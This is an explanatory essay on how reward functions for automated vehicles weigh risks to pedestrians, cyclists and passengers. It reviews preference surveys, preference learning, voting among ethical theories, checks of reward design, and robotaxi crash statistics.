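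On the narrow road, passing close carries a risk of 10 for the pedestrian and 2 for the passenger, so its utility is −10.2. Swinging out halfway carries a risk of 6.5 for each, so its utility is −9.75. The model predicts that 61 per cent of people would choose swinging out halfway over passing close.

Only the ratio of the coefficients has a clear meaning. If the respondents had been tired and answered more erratically, both coefficients might have shrunk by half, to 0.45 and 0.3. The predicted choices would be closer to fifty-fifty, but the ratio would still be 1.5. Comparing a single coefficient between two surveys is therefore unreliable, since the difference may only show that one group answered more consistently.

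### Which facts people find relevant

A survey can only measure preferences about the features its designers include. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, criticise the choice of features in the Moral Machine as lacking a clear basis. When visitors to the site spared a child, they may have thought that children can't get out of the way in time, or that children deserve the chance to live longer. Only the second reason could justify a higher moral weight.

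They asked 100 people on a university campus to rate how relevant various features were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), in life-threatening and everyday scenes:

| Feature | Life-threatening scenes | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Person's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
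| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The ratings for physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car differed significantly between the two kinds of scene. Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may therefore have to change with the situation. That is possible, but people may also have been rating how likely each problem was to arise, since damage to the car is a more realistic worry in a scene where nobody is likely to get hurt.

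The ratings can't serve as weights. In everyday scenes, physical harm scored 3.91 and damage to the car 3.80, so a reward function that used these scores would give almost equal weight to injuring a person and damaging the car. The useful result is the list of features. Participants proposed two of them, environmental harm and energy efficiency. Gros and colleagues leave it to legislators to decide which features a car may use.

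### The Ethical Goal Function

The same group then tried to estimate weights with a choice survey of 89 participants, mostly students in the Netherlands. Gros, Kester and colleagues published it in December 2025 as *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. In each of 24 scenarios, participants chose one of two actions by the car, or neither. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action and environmental harm.

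The resulting Ethical Goal Function first sorts actions into a mild group (no harm or a minor injury) and a severe group (a severe injury or a death). If the two actions fall in different groups, the car takes the milder one. If they fall in the same group, a logit model compares them on all six features, with separate coefficients for each group.

The published coefficients for the severe group show how to obtain ratios and why to be careful with them. Each row below takes the drop in utility from one change and divides it by the drop when a severe injury becomes a death:

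| Change | Coefficients | Drop in utility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injury becomes a death | 0.45 to −0.70 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Moderate distress becomes severe trauma | −0.99 to −1.54 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Victim is a child instead of over 80 | 0 to −1.30 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| Car commits a minor traffic offence | 0 to −1.71 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| Victim is not responsible instead of fully responsible | 0 to −1.89 | 1.89 | 1.64 |

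If the survey's weights are taken at face value, a minor offence (the survey's example is briefly crossing into a bus lane) matters about one and a half times as much as the difference between a severe injury and a death. With everything else equal, the model predicts that 64 per cent of people would let somebody die rather than have the car cross into the bus lane and severely injure that person. It is hard to believe that the participants meant this, because all of them said afterwards that a car should always consider physical harm, and only 13 per cent said the same about legality.

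Other coefficients are in an unexpected order. A minor offence carries a larger penalty than a moderate one (1.71 against 1.24), and harming an adult aged 20 to 49 carries a larger penalty than harming a child (1.77 against 1.30). Gros and colleagues found many pairs of coefficients so strongly correlated that it was very hard to separate their effects, and they removed or merged some to simplify the model.

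That simpler model correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent across five splits of the data. This is evidence that the choices had a pattern, but it doesn't support the coefficients in the table, because those come from the fuller model.

The first stage has even less support. No scenario in the survey asked participants to choose between a mild outcome and a severe one, so the survey did not test the rule. Gros and colleagues took it from a pilot study, in which avoiding physical harm outweighed everything else. Most people would probably want this rule when the outcomes are certain, but on a real road they are not, so the rule would also need a threshold for how likely a severe injury must be to count.

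The survey also can't show how much weight to give a pedestrian relative to a passenger, because none of the six features is whether the victim is inside the car. The model adds a fixed amount for a feature such as responsibility, regardless of the injury, whereas a moral weight multiplies the harm. A survey meant for a reward function would have to vary the risks to specific road users, as in the invented example.

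### The Ethical Decision Head

Preference learning skips the list of features. People compare two manoeuvres, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score manoeuvres so that the preferred one usually gets the higher score. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, is the logit model again:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 1 point higher than the alternative, people prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, they prefer it 88 per cent of the time. The driving policy then trains on the scores as its reward. No one writes down a moral weight, so any weights are implicit in the network.

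Mbrice and colleagues used this method to train the Ethical Decision Head, a system that takes over from a car's ordinary software when braking can't prevent a collision. It receives 40 numbers about the scene, including how many pedestrians are in each direction, and keeps the car on course or swerves it left or right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The reward was 0.3 times a base reward for hard safety constraints plus 0.7 times the learned score.

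In the utilitarian version, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. After two million training steps with human feedback, the policy chose it in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues then removed the reward model and trained the policy directly on a reward from the simulated environment, and accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

The researchers conclude that the human raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the policy accurately learned this preference. If so, the 42.5 per cent figure isn't a failure, because it measures agreement with a theory that the raters rejected.

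The evidence for this reading is thin because there were only two raters, both from a college population and with no training in ethics. One person's habits could have shaped half the data, and Mbrice and colleagues say the result may not apply to anyone else.

The pattern of errors also fits the explanation poorly. Swerving left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40, but the trained policy never swerved left. A policy that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent over the full set, which is higher than the trained policy's score.

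If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix, a policy that never swerves left could get at most 20 right. This one got 17, so it was mostly correct apart from the missing action. Mbrice and colleagues also suggest a reluctance to redirect harm, but that should have discouraged swerving in both directions. A fault in training would easily explain why the policy swerves right but never left, while no moral preference would, unless the scenarios happened to put self-sacrifice mostly on the right.

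Mbrice and colleagues report another sign of such a fault. In the caption to a plot of the learned reward against the true utilitarian one, they say the reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences, which means it learned quirks of its examples instead of a general pattern. In their discussion, however, they say the self-sacrifice was not the result of model failure.

The plot doesn't show why the utilitarian score fell, because the score would also fall if the raters sincerely disagreed with utilitarianism. A better test would be to train the reward model without some of the raters' comparisons and see whether it predicts them. If it did, the policy's behaviour would be evidence about the raters' values. It would be even simpler to count how often each rater chose self-sacrifice.

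The recovery to 90.3 per cent shows that the policy could learn the right answers from a clear reward, so the problem lay somewhere in the human feedback. It doesn't show whether the cause was the raters' values, the small number of raters or the overfitting. The two percentages may also not be comparable. The first, 42.5 per cent, is exactly 17 out of 40, but no whole number out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent, so the second must be an average or come from other scenarios. The second is also the peak of a training run, which makes any method look better than it usually performs.

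### Voting among ethical theories

The weights of 0.3 and 0.7 in that reward represent shares of influence only if the two parts use comparable scales. If the base reward ranged over 100 points and the learned score over 6, the base reward would dominate. The same problem arises when a designer combines ethical theories that measure different things.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider a designer who is unsure which moral theory is right and gives each one a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences add up to 1 and may come from the designer or from a survey. The simplest reward multiplies each theory's score by its credence and adds the results. A theory can then gain influence just because its scores are larger numbers, so they propose two voting methods whose results don't depend on the size of the units.

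In Nash voting, each theory has an equal number of votes, which a separate learning program casts for or against the available actions. The votes are weighted by the theory's credence. When there is only one decision to make, each program puts all its votes on its favourite action. The theory with the higher credence then determines the outcome, even if its credence is only slightly higher and little is at stake according to that theory.

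In variance voting, the software computes the votes from the theory's actual scores:

vote for an action = credence × (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The narrow road shows the difference. Suppose one view cares about the total risk and another only about the pedestrian's risk, and the designer finds them equally plausible. The standard deviations come from this one scene:

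| Option | Total risk | Pedestrian's risk | Vote of the first view | Vote of the second view | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.49 | −0.59 | −0.10 |
| Swing out halfway | 0.013 | 0.0065 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Swing out fully | 0.016 | 0.002 | −0.69 | 0.64 | −0.05 |

Under variance voting, the car swings out halfway, which is neither view's first choice, if credence in the first view is between about 44 and 64 per cent. Under Nash voting, the car would never swing out halfway. It would pass close with 51 per cent credence in the first view and swing out fully with 49 per cent.

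Variance voting also produces a moral weight. In this example, it ranks the options exactly as the basic formula would with a pedestrian weight of 1.52, so a designer can use it to convert beliefs about moral theories into a ratio between road users' weights.

However, that ratio depends heavily on which options are included. Suppose the car could also steer straight at an oncoming van, with a risk of 0.012 for the pedestrian and 0.200 for the passenger. This option is the worst under both views, but it greatly increases the spread of the first view's scores. Dividing by the larger spread makes that view's votes on the other options tiny, and the implied pedestrian weight rises from 1.52 to about 24. Adding an option that nobody would choose therefore makes the car swing out fully. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same flaw when they added a "doomsday" action to a simulated trolley problem. A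 designer could reduce this effect by calculating the spread once over a broad set of ordinary scenes, but would then have to decide which scenes to include.

In *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues compared Nash voting and variance voting after adding a third theory, justice, to utilitarianism and deontology (which judges the car's own actions by rules). They also added jaywalkers and animals to the trolley problems. They judged variance voting better, because Nash voting failed to distinguish between small and large groups of people. All of these tests used a small grid with a trolley and a switch, so they provide evidence about the voting methods but not about driving.

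Voting also leaves many numbers for the designer to choose. Under the theory of justice, Pradhan and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for diverting the trolley into somebody, another 1 if the victim is human and another 1 if the victim was crossing legally. If these add up, as their formula suggests, a person crossing legally counts 1.5 times as much as a jaywalker, so the theory contains a moral weight that no vote decided.

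Ecoffet and Lehman show that a policy can be trained on many different credences and take the current ones as an input. This would be useful in a real car, because a designer who changed their mind about the theories could change the car's behaviour without retraining the policy.

### Whose preferences should count

Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow public opinion, though they warn of a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices children. The need for public acceptance is a practical reason to know what people prefer, but it doesn't make their preferences right. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Goodall objects that the public endorsed some unethical choices, such as saving dogs before criminals.

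Bigman and Gray imagine a survey that forces people to choose between black and white victims. The results might show a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted racist cars on the road. The same reasoning applies to sex and social status. The conflict between public preference and equal treatment is smaller than the Moral Machine suggested, since most people choose equal treatment when that is an option. German law forbids weighting lives by personal features in unavoidable emergencies, whatever people prefer.

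The case for using people's stated preferences is stronger on questions that equal treatment leaves open, such as how much delay or extra risk passengers should accept to protect people outside the car. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so the choice would affect them in both roles, whereas a weight based on sex or status would put the same people at a disadvantage on every trip.

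The studies so far have surveyed a narrow group. The Moral Machine's participants were self-selected, and four fifths of those in the Ethical Goal Function survey were 18 to 24 years old. Only 8 per cent of the latter survey's participants mainly travelled by car, while 36 per cent cycled and 19 per cent walked. Commuters in a city built around cars might give quite different answers about cyclists. Young children are also at risk but can't answer such surveys. A representative sample would help, but where cyclists are a small minority, drivers would still largely decide how much a cyclist's safety counts.

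Even if the right people were surveyed, they would disagree with one another. In the Ethical Goal Function survey, agreement was 0.29 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues rightly reply that people can legitimately hold different values, but a reward function still needs a single number for each weight.

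Suppose six people in ten want a pedestrian weight of 1 and the other four want 3. A car that uses the median, 1, passes close to the pedestrian on the narrow road, but one that uses the mean, 1.8, swings out fully. Somebody has to choose between the mean and the median, because the survey results don't determine which to use.

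## How can one check that the weights do what was intended?

Giving pedestrians a weight of 2 doesn't guarantee that the trained car will protect them accordingly. The reward as a whole may tolerate too many crashes, the policy may not have learned the weights, or the car may mistake a pedestrian for something else. Before training, a designer can use simple arithmetic to work out how many crashes a reward tolerates.

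### The indifference test

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, propose eight checks for reward functions. One of them compares three trips: the car arrives, crashes halfway, or stays parked. At some crash probability, q, driving and staying parked earn the same reward on average:

reward for staying parked = (1 − q) × reward for arriving + q × reward for crashing

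The car earns more reward by driving than by not setting off if the real crash probability is below q, and less if it is above q. So q is the highest crash risk at which the reward does not favor staying put.

Knox and colleagues calculated this for nine rewards published between 2017 and 2020. Seven of them gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked, so a car maximising any of those seven would drive even if a crash were certain. The most cautious of the nine allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the one Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. That estimate is rough, since they simply multiplied the age group's usual crash rate by 37, but no plausible correction would account for a 2,000-fold difference.

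The trained cars didn't necessarily crash this often. A car can usually earn more reward by arriving than by crashing, so training still pushes it towards safer driving. But the test shows that, under all nine rewards, a car would set off even when it couldn't drive any more safely, for example in thick fog.

### What has changed since

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no other method for validating driving rewards, and they warned that the eight checks are hard to do by hand in complex traffic. Reward design has become more varied, and some designers now penalise risk as well as crashes. In dense simulated traffic, the 2025 reward by Abouelazm and colleagues reduced the collision rate to 38.8 per cent, from about 62 per cent with two simpler versions, but that is still far too high for real roads.

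Other designs make the strictness of the reward easier to see or change. *CRAFT* (2026) uses one reward for progress, rules and collisions, and a separate one for safety alone. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), many simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Each car's penalty for hitting another vehicle is scaled by a random coefficient between 0 and 1, which the policy receives as an input. At 10 m/s, the penalty for cars with the highest coefficient equals the reward for reaching eight waypoints along the route. For a car with a coefficient of 0.1, it is smaller than the reward for reaching one. The low coefficients are intentional, because the purpose is to fill the simulator with varied drivers.

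Newer reward functions do not always weigh crashes against progress better than older ones did. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. Ignoring its other terms, driving has a higher expected reward than staying put whenever the probability of a crash is below 66.7 per cent.

Designers often choose a penalty meant to outweigh everything else. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* describes its collision penalty this way. Mbrice and colleagues set a penalty of 100 for deliberately driving through a pedestrian to spare others, which is more than the car could gain by doing so. This works when the harm is certain, but when the harm is only possible, the car multiplies the penalty by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 points counts as only one point.

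### The right ratio at the wrong level

Li and Okhrin give their car a reward of 25 for arriving, a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and a penalty of 10 for hitting a vehicle. Staying parked earns nothing. If the only possible crash is with a pedestrian and its probability is q, driving and parking have the same expected reward when 25(1 − q) = 15q, so q is 62.5 per cent. If the only possible crash is with a vehicle, q is 71.4 per cent.

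The ratio of 1.5 between the two penalties might be defensible, but at this level it hardly matters, because the car would accept a better-than-even chance of hitting either. The next table keeps the ratio and raises both penalties:

| Penalty for hitting a pedestrian | Penalty for hitting a vehicle | Accepted risk of hitting a pedestrian | Accepted risk of hitting a vehicle | Ratio of accepted risks |
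|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 62.5% | 71.4% | 1.14 |
| 150 | 100 | 14.3% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 25 million | 16.7 million | 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 1.5 |

Penalties that are too low also weaken the effect of the ratio between them. A crash loses the car the 25 points for arriving as well as the penalty, so the total loss is 40 points for one crash and 35 for the other, which is nearly the same. The car treats the two crashes as differently as the designer intended only when the penalties are far larger than 25 points.

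A standard of one crash in a million trips is roughly the rate at which human drivers have serious crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, or about one per million trips if a trip is five miles long.

The same arithmetic works for choices made while driving. Suppose a car can either wait behind a cyclist and lose 2 points, or overtake at once. With Li and Okhrin's numbers, overtaking has the higher expected reward until the chance of hitting the cyclist reaches 5 per cent. A designer who would never accept that risk to avoid a short delay can see that the penalty for hitting a cyclist is too low.

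The terms left out can raise or lower the accepted risk. Li and Okhrin also reward speed and progress. If these added 20 points over a whole trip and 10 by the halfway point, the accepted risk of hitting a pedestrian would rise to 90 per cent. Discounting lowers the accepted risk when the crash comes before the arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a one-minute trip and a crash halfway, the risk under the original numbers falls to 7.6 per cent. Some rewards also include what *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls a collision-free-driving bonus, a small reward for every step without a crash. A parked car would receive it too, which raises the total reward for staying put.

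A separate limit on risk matters even more. EthicAR, the planner these numbers come from, has such a limit, so its reward alone doesn't determine how much risk it accepts. The designer then has to test the limit. Suppose the risk cost totals 0.3 for a safe trip and 6 for a trip that ends in a crash, and the limit on the average total is 0.6. The limit would allow a crash in about 5 per cent of trips, which is much stricter than 62.5 per cent but still far too lax for a real road.

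### Why designers don't just raise the penalty

A penalty of 25 million makes learning very difficult. If the software misjudges the probability of a crash by one in a million, its estimate of the total reward is off by 25 points, as much as the car gets for completing the trip. The car also crashes constantly early in training, so it may learn not to move, which Knox and colleagues point out is the correct policy for a car that drives so badly.

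*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that excessive punishment can lead a car to wait for the training episode to end. Its reward deducts 200 for a collision and adds the car's speed in metres per second at each step. Ignoring the smaller terms, 25 steps at the target speed of 8 m/s offset the collision penalty. The designers avoided a car that refuses to move, but a long drive scores higher than staying parked even if it ends in a crash.

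Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision penalty that grows to its full value as the car improves. A designer who gradually raises penalties based on moral weights should multiply them all by the same factor, to keep the ratios between road users constant. Knox and colleagues also propose measuring the reward in money, since most people would find it easier to judge a penalty of 15 dollars for hitting a pedestrian than one of 15 points.

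Other people need the full design to run these checks. Of ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. All eight teams that explained how they chose their rewards had tuned them by trial and error until the car drove well. Someone who tunes a reward this way can easily change how much a cyclist counts while trying to make the steering smoother.

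### Inferring weights from behaviour

When the reward is secret, an outsider can try to work backwards from what the car does. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, starts with a car that must decide whether to brake for an object that could be a pedestrian or a bag. The car brakes when its suspicion exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold means that it misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for more bags. If the designer chose the best threshold for the car's values, then at that threshold a slight change would bring equal gains and losses:

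cost of braking for a bag ÷ cost of missing a pedestrian = (extra share of pedestrians caught ÷ extra share of bags braked for) × (number of pedestrians ÷ number of bags)

Suppose a car encounters 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are pedestrians and the rest are bags. Lowering its braking threshold slightly would make it brake for another 0.1 per cent of the pedestrians and another 1 per cent of the bags, which is one more pedestrian and 990 more bags. If the car keeps its current threshold, it treats missing a pedestrian as about 990 times as bad as braking for a bag. Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated decision-makers with known ratios of this kind and recovered the ratios from their decisions.

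For continuous choices such as speed, Bontempi looks at how each risk would change if the car drove slightly faster. In a simple simulation of a 250-kilometre trip, ten speed rules trade the risk of an accident against the risk of being late. The most aggressive rules greatly increase accident risk for a small reduction in lateness.

The published formula for turning these changes into a weight mistakenly adds up the ratio of the two changes at every moment. It should add up each kind of change first and then divide the totals. If the ratio were 6 at each of ten moments, the published formula would give 60 instead of 6. The mistake is easy to fix and doesn't affect the method for braking decisions.

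The same idea could reveal moral weights, though Bontempi did not try this. Suppose a car is passing a cyclist, and moving another 10 centimetres away would lower the cyclist's risk by 0.0004 and raise the passenger's by 0.0006. If the car stays where it is, and that position maximizes its reward, the cyclist's weight is 1.5 times the passenger's.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the car behaves optimally. A car may pass cyclists too closely because it encountered few of them in training, and this lack of skill would be mistaken for a low weight on cyclists. The method also needs accurate risk estimates. If the car's software rates a gap as safe and the investigator's model doesn't, the difference will look like a difference in values. Bontempi gives the example of a car trained in the Arizona desert and then used in Naples. Its driving style would imply a lower weight on human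 life in Naples, although the car was unchanged.

### Changing only the road user

A more direct test is to run a scene twice and change the type of road user, for example from a cyclist to a pedestrian or a truck, while keeping the road, the speeds and the other traffic the same. Knox and colleagues describe a similar test for loopholes, which compares a trip that contains bad behaviour with a copy altered just enough to remove it.

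The tester can check the reward function alone before training the car. If it gives the same score to equally close passes of a cyclist and a truck, the weights aren't working. If the scores differ as intended but the trained car treats both the same, the problem lies in the training or in the policy's input. Li and Okhrin's policy, for instance, can tell pedestrians from cyclists only by how they move.

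A car may treat a pedestrian and a truck driver differently because the pedestrian is more easily hurt, so a difference in behaviour doesn't by itself show a difference in moral weight. To separate the two, the tester can find the level of passenger risk at which the car's decision changes. Suppose swinging out on a narrow road reduces a pedestrian's risk by 0.008. The tester moves an oncoming van closer with each run, so that swinging out becomes more dangerous for the passenger. If the car stops swinging out once the added passenger risk exceeds 0.016, the pedestrian's weight is 2. For a truck driver with a weight of 0.8, the car should stop swinging out once the added passenger risk exceeds 0.8 times the reduction in the driver's risk. That reduction is probably much less than 0.008.

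With situation-dependent weights, the tester repeats this measurement at several distances. Under the illustrative formula given earlier, a car's weight for a pedestrian should be 1.43 times its weight for a truck driver at 90 metres, 1.67 times at 60 metres and 2.5 times at 30 metres. If the measured ratio is the same at every distance, the car has learned a fixed weight. The tester can also change who is in the vehicle, since under that formula the same pedestrian should have less weight in front of a school bus.

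Swaps can also uncover weights that nobody intended. The car should treat two adults the same way if they differ only in their clothes or skin colour. But a single pair of runs proves little. Even if the car yields to a pedestrian in 90 runs out of 100 and to a truck in 84, the gap could easily be due to chance. Training is also partly random, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several separately trained policies.

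### When the car mistakes the road user

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, switching instead between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each switch, it did not use her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to detect in time that she was walking into the car's lane. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing. The board named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

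If that car had used moral weights of 2 for pedestrians, 1.5 for cyclists and 1 for everything else, Herzberg's weight would have switched between 1 and 1.5 and never reached 2. But even a weight of 100 might not have saved her, because the software's estimate of the collision probability was close to zero while it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

Weights by type therefore depend on perception, and a designer has to decide what the car should do when an object's type is uncertain. Li and Okhrin avoid the question by assuming that the car always correctly identifies what is around it. A better approach is to average over the possible types. The software multiplies the probability of each type by that type's weight, collision probability and harm, then adds up the results.

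Suppose the software thinks an object is a vehicle with 60 per cent probability and a pedestrian with 40 per cent. The weights are 1 and 2, the harms are 0.05 and 0.43, and the collision probability is the same for both. There are three ways to calculate the weighted harm:

| Method | Calculation | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use the most likely type | 1 × 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average the weights and harms separately, then multiply | 1.4 × 0.202 | 0.28 |
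| Multiply weight and harm for each type, then average | 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.86 | 0.37 |

Only the last method is right. Using the most likely type ignores a 40 per cent chance that the object is a person. Averaging the weight and the harm separately gives too low a figure because the type with the higher weight also suffers more harm.

Averaging also prevents sudden jumps in the weighted harm. If the probability of a pedestrian rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the average rises from 0.41 to 0.50, while the most-likely-type method jumps from 0.05 to 0.86. An object that is probably a bag but has a 10 per cent chance of being a pedestrian still gets a weighted harm of 0.086.

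The averages are accurate only if the probabilities are. A designer can check the probabilities against labelled recordings. Of the objects that the software rates as 40 per cent likely to be pedestrians, about 40 per cent should be pedestrians. The check should cover each type of road user separately. If the software often classifies cyclists as vehicles with high probability, cyclists will get less protection than their weight implies. The swapped-road-user test should start from simulated sensor data, because it will miss these errors if the tester supplies each object's type directly.

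### Crash data from robotaxis

Robotaxis now drive enough to allow comparisons by type of road user. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last column treats that number as exact and shows how far chance alone could have affected the reduction, at the usual 95 per cent level:

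| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

An earlier study of 56.7 million miles, which Waymo announced in 2025, found reductions of 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The ranges around these figures overlap too much to show that the cars take the most care around pedestrians.

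Independent researchers also find fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read individual crash reports and counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers. The study covers about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024 (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

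Waymo publishes its mileage, a list of its crashes and its methods of comparison. It also says it uses an internal safety framework and a safety case to decide whether new software is ready. The crash statistics don't include a reward function or any figure for how the car weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's.

One can't infer the weights from crash figures either. A car with equal weights and excellent sensors could hit fewer cyclists than a car with a high cyclist weight and poor sensors. Crashes also depend heavily on what other people do. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars were rarely the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a Waymo that had already stopped. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the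 company's report, which lists serious injuries to the cyclist. A count that ignores fault would include this crash, although no weight in the Waymo's software could have prevented it.

Comparing passengers with people outside the car is even harder. Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the number of injuries regardless of the weights, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes in reporting on the IIHS study. Waymo also classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash in which the car injured a passenger to spare a cyclist would count the same as the reverse.

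Records of ordinary driving would reveal more. An operator could publish how much room its cars leave and how fast they go when passing cyclists, pedestrians and trucks on similar roads, and how this changes when the car is empty. Crash investigators can sometimes learn even more about how a car made its decisions. In Tempe, the car's data showed how its software had classified Herzberg and what path it had predicted for her. According to Teoh and colleagues, the same safety board has opened an investigation into a Waymo that hit a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Similar data from that car could show whether it slowed down because children were likely to be nearby, or only once it detected the child.
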